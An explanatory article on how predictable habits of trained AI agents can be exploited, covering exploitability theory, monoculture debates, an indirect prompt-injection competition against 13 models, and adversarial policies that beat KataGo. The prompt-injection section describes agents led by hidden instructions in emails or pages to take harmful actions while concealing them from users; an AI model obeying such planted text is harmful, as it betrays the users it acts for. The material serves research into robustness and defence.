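# Exploiting the Predictable Habits of Widely Deployed AI Agents

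## How a predictable habit becomes a weakness

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and acts in it, such as a program that plays Go or a language model that can browse the web and place orders. Developers make most agents by training, in which the system adjusts itself over many examples or rounds of practice until it does well on them. They then release the agent, often to many users at once. Training produces a way of acting, called a policy, and policies have regularities. An agent may favor one color over another, or the first item on a list over the second. Most of the time these regularities do no harm, and many of them are the reason the agent works at all. They become a weakness when somebody studies them and arranges a game, task or web page in which they make the agent fail.

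### From inductive bias to habit

Infinitely many general rules fit the same observations, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains, so a learner that generalizes beyond its examples must favor some rules over others. The assumptions that lead it to do so are called its inductive bias, and they are built in by its architecture, training method or data. The word "bias" is neutral here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose definition *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, used it for whatever leads a learner to prefer one general rule to another when the training examples do not decide between them.

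A learner's inductive bias can give the trained agent a heuristic, which is a habit of perception or choice that usually works. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in computer-generated mazes. Going to the yellow object and going to the line both earned the full reward, so the training did not separate the two rules. When the agent was then placed in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time over 102 trials, not counting those in which the only way to the gem led through the line. Since the training data fit both rules, an inductive bias in the network or the training method must have favored color, which led the agent to the heuristic of following yellow. Anyone who knew about this heuristic could steer the agent by placing a yellow gem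 in the maze.

Training data can also affect what an agent learns. In CoinRun, a platform game that the same researchers used, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right, and it generally ran past the coin when the researchers placed it at random. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made this error much rarer.

A model's architecture also shapes its habits, though less obviously. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. But when the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed between slices of the data. They concluded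 that the model behaved as if it had learned heuristics for particular tasks instead of Newton's laws.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training it had no information about which bins were close together. After Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and stabilized the training, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. A model with a long history fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, while one limited to the last few positions came to represent forces. Two models can therefore predict the same orbits well but have quite different habits, and the difference may not show until someone gives them a new kind of task.

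### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

If every learner must favor some solutions over others, there should be problems on which that preference hurts it. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves this for methods that search for the best value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Averaged over every possible function, any two such methods perform equally well, so going uphill is no better a way to find a maximum than going downhill. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others.

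*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a no-free-lunch example for prediction that is small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, the same as guessing.

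A cook who knows a rule for predicting the next meal can make it fail every time by working out each day what the rule predicts and serving the opposite.

But real adversaries seldom have anything like the cook's complete control over the oatmeal. The no free lunch theorems also give every possible problem the same weight, and almost all possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce a data set. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string of bits can reproduce it is below one in 500,000. Real data sets compress readily, and neural networks tend toward simple patterns, some even before training. The problems on which a good learner must do badly are therefore mostly patternless ones that nobody would pose.

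Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that weighting all problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They reject the popular reading that all algorithms are equivalent but accept the narrower lesson that any procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, grants part of this. He writes that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. In one of his examples, a scientist compares several learning methods on held-out data and adopts the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, this rule wins as often as choosing the method that did best, but Wolpert concedes that problems on which it wins are "difficult to actually produce". He still maintains that the structure of real problems does not justify any particular method unless someone can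 show that the method suits that structure.

The theorems therefore offer an adversary only a little encouragement. They establish that failures exist, but not whether those failures are realistic or easy to find. They also concern whole learning problems. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner handles badly and inputs that defeat a model after training, and an adversary looks for the latter. How much an adversary could gain from finding such inputs depends on the particular agent, and game theory has a measure for it.

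### Exploitability

The measure is called exploitability: how much an opponent who knows an agent's policy can gain over what perfect play by that agent would allow. It is simplest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play by both sides gives such a game a fixed average result, its minimax value. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), the exploitability of the first player's strategy σ₁ is

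ε₁(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

where b₂(σ₁) is what the second player earns with a best response and v₂* is what the second player earns when both play perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a tie, the minimax value is zero. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same move can expect the following average scores per round.

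| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 points a round, or about 25 points over a hundred rounds. An agent that played each move a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero. But the rock-heavy agent also breaks even against an opponent who picks moves at random. Its habit does no harm until an opponent notices it, and a record of matches against random opponents would not reveal it.

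In the 100-game matches of *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model given ordinary instructions tried to vary its moves but still showed biases that a strong opponent could exploit. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), the adversary read the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. Aligned models, which are further trained to be helpful and well behaved, did worse at this game than base models, which lack that training. To see why, the researchers examined how deterministic each model's choices were.

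In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on matching pennies, a game in which one player gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by mismatching. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option, called Top. Perfect play for that player is still to choose Top half the time, because any other frequency gives the opponent something to predict. When they reasoned before answering, all six models chose Top more often as the prize rose, reaching 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at the largest prize. People behaved similarly in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same payoff ratios, where 96 percent chose Top.

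An opponent who counted on this and always mismatched Top would earn an average of at least 1.95 times the base prize per round, while perfect play would limit the opponent to 1.5 times. A random-number tool made the models much better at following probabilities that Foster prescribed, but most remained exploitable in the game because there a model must first choose the right probabilities itself.

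An exploitability score doesn't measure how hard a weakness is for an opponent to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns, which are both maximally exploitable. The paper suggests also considering how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win.

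In large games, nobody can compute exactly how much the best possible opponent could win against an agent, because that would mean working through the whole tree of possible play. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent and treat its winnings as a lower bound. If that opponent fails to win, the result proves little, because a better one might have succeeded.

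### What an adversary needs

To exploit an agent's habit, an adversary must know the habit and have some control over what the agent encounters. The agent must also either stay the same or exist in many copies.

Finding the weakness may be the hard part. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reason that a Go program must have weak spots, because perfect play in so large a game is out of reach. But they expect the ones that are easy to find to be gone already, because such programs learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), which tends to expose and remove them.

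The adversary does not need much control. In a game, legal moves are enough. The opponents that Wang and colleagues trained against the Go program KataGo could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for a way of acting that stays within the ordinary rules but has been trained to make one particular victim fail. Outside games, the equivalent might be a seller's control over their own product page.

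Timbers and colleagues point out that once a victim's policy stops changing, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem for its opponent, with the victim as part of the environment. The opponent can then use standard training methods to search for a best response. A person who keeps losing to paper in rock-paper-scissors will eventually play less rock, but a released model with fixed weights can't adjust unless it keeps a record of earlier rounds and uses it. Wang and colleagues describe running a trained model with static weights as the common case.

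How much work the search takes also depends on what the adversary can see of the victim. It takes the least work with access to the weights, the numbers inside the network that training has set. The adversary can use them to calculate how a small change in the input will alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

Many adversaries can only send queries and observe the responses, which vary in how much they reveal. Wang and colleagues let their adversary evaluate the victim's network on any board position without seeing its weights, an arrangement they call gray-box access. Any attacker who can run a copy of the program has this access. The rock-paper-scissors adversary that read off move probabilities had similarly rich information, whereas a customer of a commercial chatbot may see only the finished answer. An adversary who cannot query the victim at all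 and has only a similar agent to practice on is in the weakest position. Its success depends on transfer, meaning that an exploit developed against one agent also works on another.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless it is clear which attempts were counted, because a rate over all attempts is not comparable to a rate over only those that had already worked on another model. Monoculture means that many users or institutions rely on the same system or on closely similar ones. Foster expects that people who delegate decisions to one model may inherit its strategic biases together. If those biases persist across deployments, experience against one agent could help an opponent against the others, and each new user would give opponents more reason to learn the model's weaknesses.

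## Three views of how serious the problem is

Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is. Some argue that people who run the same system share its weaknesses, so one exploit can reach them all. Others argue that the case against shared systems is weaker than it looks, and that uniformity can even improve security. A third group expects the weaknesses to persist and wants to limit the damage. Most of these arguments predate today's AI agents and concern operating systems or hiring software, so not all of them apply to agents.

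### Shared weaknesses make shared deployment dangerous

The best-known warning about software monoculture concerns Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argues that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it can cascade from one machine to the next. A society can concentrate its defenses around a few unique targets, but not around millions of home and office computers, nearly all of which then had the same flaws. The paper argues that the Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the next machine they reached was likely to be similar to the last.

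An identical backup machine protects against random breakdowns, because two machines seldom fail at the same moment by chance, but an attack that works on one also works on the other. Only a different kind of machine protects against such an attack. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

They did not expect patches to solve the problem. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, faster than most users could keep up with, and operators of critical systems hesitated to install patches they had not tested. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used had been available for six months.

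Copies of one AI agent share their habits just as copies of Windows shared their flaws, so this part of the argument applies directly to agents, but the part about cascades applies less well. A worm uses each infected computer to reach the next, whereas a web page that misleads a shopping agent affects only the agents that visit it. Such an exploit can spread by itself only where agents read what other agents write.

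A shared system can also do harm without any attacker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with chance deciding which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate algorithm. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking with the same errors.

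A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy ranking in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the algorithm's. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for a firm. On average, a firm hires someone of the following value:

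| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks for itself** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would get if the algorithm did not exist. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a strong candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second, independent ranking might have caught the mistake.

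Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that picks second must also do better when its competitor ranks less accurately.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own ranking. Making the algorithm more accurate eventually leaves the other firm indifferent between the two. At that point, a firm that shares the algorithm does only as well as one that ranks for itself against a competitor using the algorithm. But a firm that ranks for itself would do better if its competitor did the same, because the competitor would then be less accurate. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the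 algorithm. A slightly more accurate algorithm gives both a definite reason to adopt it and still leaves them worse off than if neither did.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model but not in all other models. In the Plackett-Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses can also be small, about 4 percent in one of the paper's examples and 0.551 against 0.552 per firm in another. But if some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce, sharing the algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

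In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the concern to systems that share only some parts, such as training data or a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. They proposed that such systems tend to fail the same people. Their measure divides the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, both should fail 1 percent of people. If both fail 3 percent, the measure is 3.

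The researchers trained models for several prediction tasks on German credit records and US census data, sometimes using the same records across tasks and sometimes using separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the measure, even though the models' error rates were nearly identical, so the effect could not have been detected from accuracy figures alone.

Models built on the same foundation model did not always share more failures. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on the foundation model CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning peculiarities of the celebrity photographs. On text, the failures overlapped most when the foundation model stayed unchanged, as predicted. But a method that changed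 only 0.08 percent of its parameters produced about as much overlap as one that changed them all. How much models have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail on the same cases.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why shared data can matter so much. If a certain kind of case makes up 1 percent of a population, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and it takes a sample of 459 to bring that chance below 1 percent. Models trained on a sample with no such cases all lack the same information, and training more models on it does not help. The paper also shows that when errors come from randomness in training instead, repeated training on the same data can make a failure shared by all the models less likely.

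In all this work on shared algorithms and data, the failures are accidental, whereas an adversary would bring them about on purpose.

### The danger is overstated

Manish Raghavan, who helped develop the hiring model, has since co-written a defense of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan first address the most prominent objection, that someone rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They reply that when a firm loses its first choice to a competitor, it moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm may get the job at another. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm.

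They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms, treating all rankings as equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one third either way.

Hedden and Raghavan concede more about information. Separate algorithms collectively hold more information than a single algorithm of the same quality, but a shared algorithm could pool it. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates picked the best people. Separate rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking built on a single estimate came last. Hedden and Raghavan admit that pooling may be impractical.

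They find another objection more compelling, that nobody may try the better alternative if everyone follows the same recommendations. They use a simple model in which people choose between two options and always pick the one that looks better so far. They prove that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. They add that real platforms deliberately experiment, which weakens the objection.

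Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. In support, they cite Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), who generalize the 2021 hiring model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* and prove that when firms choose for themselves, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg worked on the 2021 model and on *Monoculture Robust Learning*.) That guarantee still allows a loss of up to half, but Hedden and Raghavan write that the loss can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

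Hedden and Raghavan do not consider deliberate attacks in their paper. They mention computer security only in a footnote to an analogy with farming, and their main cases are hiring, lending and college admissions. Their closest example to an adversary is a candidate who games a score by raising it without getting better at the job. They accept that a single score might make gaming more tempting. But they point out that a candidate facing many algorithms could still choose one to game, and that averaging the algorithms' scores could make gaming less worthwhile.

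Their answer about exclusion also relies on scarcity. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but the same misleading page can defeat every copy of an agent that visits it. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that scarcity matters. If every film jury used the same ranking, one actor could win all the awards, and more actors would go without than if each jury had its own. An attack on identical agents is more like the film awards than the job market, so this defense does not refute the argument of Geer and colleagues.

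Computer security researchers have defended uniformity while directly addressing the threat from attackers. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the risks. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

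| Attack | Weakness it uses | Effect of one standard system | Effect of varied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by whoever sets up the machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one secure setup | Hurts, because some machine is probably set up badly |
| Technology | Design or programming errors | Hurts, because every machine has the same errors | Helps, because one attack cannot reach every machine |
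| Trust | Machines that trust one another too readily | Leaves fewer kinds of entry point | Hurts, because one weak machine opens the way to the rest |

The report considers configuration attacks the most common and advises the Air Force to go ahead. For technology attacks it recommends artificial diversity, which randomly changes low-level details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps its data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on those details will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense".

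This is only partly reassuring for AI agents. A habit that comes from training most resembles a technology flaw, the kind that uniformity makes worse. Artificial diversity is also a poor remedy, because randomizing low-level details leaves a program's behavior unchanged, and a habit of perception or choice is part of that behavior. According to Schneider's report, artificial diversity similarly does not protect ordinary software from attacks that exploit what an interface was designed to do.

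Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report on Windows, later questioned the value of modest variety. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators. He also considers two systems little better than one, since the diversity of South American potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties. This weakens the case for the 50 percent cap, because two systems would be enough to meet it.

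Identical copies can even help protect one another. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of a program jointly watch for flaws and attacks, with each copy alerting the others when it detects one.

Central maintenance may be the best argument for shared AI agents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can learn from attacks on any of its users and update the model for all of them at once. The Slammer worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch, but users of a hosted model do not have to install anything. The developer cannot update downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Even for hosted models, the argument depends on the developer knowing how to remove an exploitable habit without creating another.

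### The habits will remain, so limit what they can cost

If developers cannot remove every exploitable habit, they can still design the surrounding system so that failures do less damage. This idea comes from computer security, where Geer and colleagues wrote that survival depends on preparing for failure. Schneider's report recommended "least privilege", which means giving each program or machine only the permissions it needs, so that attackers who take over one machine cannot easily reach the others. For AI agents, this principle means that safety should not depend on a model resisting every attempt to mislead it.

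A large public competition suggests that models will not resist every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

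The participants succeeded 8,648 times and defeated every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more robust. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. Even at the lowest rate, if each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance, an attacker who made 139 attempts would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

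Developers have since released newer models. The participants could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Their follow-up focuses on the models. They shared successful attacks with the developers and hope to update the competition every quarter.

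Limits can work even against habits that nobody has discovered. An agent that can spend at most $50 cannot lose more than that, whatever misleads it. But limits cannot prevent all harm within an agent's normal duties. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker aimed to make an email assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. An assistant that manages an inbox may well need permission to mark messages as read.

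Limits can also make a system less useful. According to Schneider's report, downloaded software often brings vulnerabilities, but banning downloads could seriously restrict what the computers can do. A limit on each agent's losses also does little to limit the total when many people use the same agent. An exploit that takes $10 from each of a million identical agents costs their users $10 million.

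### Questions that divide the views

These positions are partly compatible. A developer could offer one shared agent, maintain it centrally and restrict what it can do. How much users should rely on each measure depends largely on questions researchers can investigate.

One question is whether agents lose their exploitable habits as they become more skilled. If they do, ordinary progress will reduce the danger, but if even very strong agents keep these habits, developers will need defenses designed specifically against them.

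It also matters whether an environment's structure can mislead an agent without hidden instructions or false statements. A filter for suspicious text would not flag such an environment.

The case against shared systems is stronger if exploits transfer between agents. Users could protect themselves from an exploit that works on only one agent by switching to another, but switching will help less if the exploit also works on other agents. Whether exploits transfer may depend on how similar deployed agents are, since products from different companies can share a foundation model or training data.

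Central maintenance depends on whether defenses withstand adaptive attacks, which an adversary designs specifically against the defended system. Dziemian and colleagues point to adaptive attacks that later bypassed defenses with reported attack success rates of zero. If this keeps happening, developers who rely on repairing their agents will always be catching up with attackers, and limits on what the agents can do will matter more.

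## Does superhuman skill remove exploitable habits?

Go is a demanding test of whether agents lose exploitable habits as they become more skilled. The best Go programs overtook the best human players about ten years ago, and they learn by self-play, which should already have removed easily found weaknesses.

Earlier research left the question open. Gleave and others introduced adversarial policies in *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studied simulated humanoid robots competing against each other. As Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), those robots performed below human level, so they might have been vulnerable only because they were not very good. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which they expected to be unusually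 hard to exploit.

### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to look ahead, spending more time on the most promising lines of play. Its number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best humans.

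The network trained on games it played against itself, learning to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which produced better games for training. By the time of the study, training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

Theory gave some reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses. Idealized self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium has zero exploitability. Real self-play can fail to converge in games like rock-paper-scissors, where strategies beat one another in a loop. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such loops become rarer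 in games like Go as the players get better.

### Two ways to beat it

Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from them. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network for both players. The adversary began with a random network and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against older versions from KataGo's public training history and moved it to a harder opponent whenever it won often enough.

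The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left some stones in the area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, ending the game while it was ahead. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and set up to use, the area did not count for KataGo while those stones were still there. Human players would normally agree that the stones were lost and give KataGo the area.

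This weakness took little computing to find and was easy to fix. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13 percent of the computing that went into KataGo. When KataGo used just eight visits of search, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, although a version that used more computing to simulate KataGo's search in full still won 88 percent. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which played ordinary Go about as well as before.

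When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. A human player would normally see the danger and save the stones. But KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

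Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic exploit. It also worked when KataGo searched.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The results for the unpatched version show that the patch did not create the weakness. With only 50 games, the last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but the decline fits the researchers' other tests, in which more search also made KataGo harder to exploit. Search is still not a practical defense, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Its benefit is probably limited partly because it relies on the network to select moves and evaluate the resulting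 positions. If the network misjudges rings, the search may not closely examine the moves that threaten them.

The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU days to train, about 109 times as much compute as the passing adversary needed, though some of it went into games against opponents that used search. That much compute is out of reach for a casual opponent, but it is only roughly 14 percent of what KataGo's own training took.

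Further self-play removed some of KataGo's weaknesses but left it with different ones. Early in its training, the cyclic adversary learned to beat an old KataGo network, but the same strategy did not work well against two later networks. By the end of its training, the adversary beat the two later networks but did poorly against the old one.

A private replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, also lost in this way. Timbers and colleagues, working at about the same time, trained an opponent that won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

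### Winning without playing well

An opponent that beats KataGo might just be better at Go. Wang and colleagues write that they would hesitate to call such a program an attack, even if it had needed only a fraction of KataGo's training. They therefore tested their two adversaries against people, and both lost to amateurs.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. If general skill decided all these games, a program good enough to beat KataGo would easily beat an amateur. The adversary must therefore win by exploiting a weakness in KataGo that amateurs do not share, rather than through greater general skill. Even extremely strong play does not protect a program from circular results like those in rock-paper-scissors.

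The scores fit this explanation. The *Cyclic attack* page on the project's website has ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Games between well-matched strong players are usually much closer. The adversary seems to depend almost entirely on capturing the ring, with little to fall back on when that fails.

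Go programs normally play better with more search, but giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs would ordinarily have almost no chance against either. The adversary also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and its frequent wrong predictions put it at a disadvantage.

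A person who could adapt did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the exploit without computer assistance. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the project ran on a public Go server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so outsiders cannot examine its network or practice on their own copy.

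The computer adversary's low transfer rates therefore understate how widely these programs share the weakness. The programs respond differently in the moves leading up to a ring, so an adversary trained on only one of them can fail against the others, but a person can adjust to the differences.

Pelrine even won after giving the bot a handicap of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone advantage to compete with KataGo in July 2026. He won the match two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin played the second game cautiously, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He opened with a long standard sequence called the Flying Dagger, which left less of the board open,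 and then protected the lead of about 17 points that the two stones had given him. Shin had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

The best player in the world needed a head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means, while a weaker player who knew about the exploit could beat it even after giving it a head start. The comparison is inexact because the two cases involved different versions of KataGo under different conditions.

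Strong Go programs have also shared weaknesses other than the ring. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, yet it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn, as *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes. In an online discussion of the KataGo attacks, Tony Wang, the first author of the KataGo study, named the Flying Dagger as another shared weakness. Developers have since found specific remedies for both. Wang suggested that programs with similar training methods or networks may learn similar heuristics and so end up with the same flaws.

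### Where the habit comes from

The first programs beaten by the cyclic exploit probably all used convolutional networks, so this type of network was an obvious possible cause. A convolutional network processes each point on the board together with its immediate neighbors, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which might fail on large groups. On this account, the network's inductive bias toward local patterns would have produced a heuristic that works on nearly every group but fails on large rings.

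Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate each part of the board to every other part. They trained it for 563 GPU days, entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of the best humans. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals, in which the program beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li and then beat Li in a rematch.

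The new program had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand with a cyclic attack. The program misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The weakness therefore does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper vision transformer, or another kind of network, would avoid it. Their program was also weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, so the experiment does not show whether a transformer as strong as KataGo would have the weakness.

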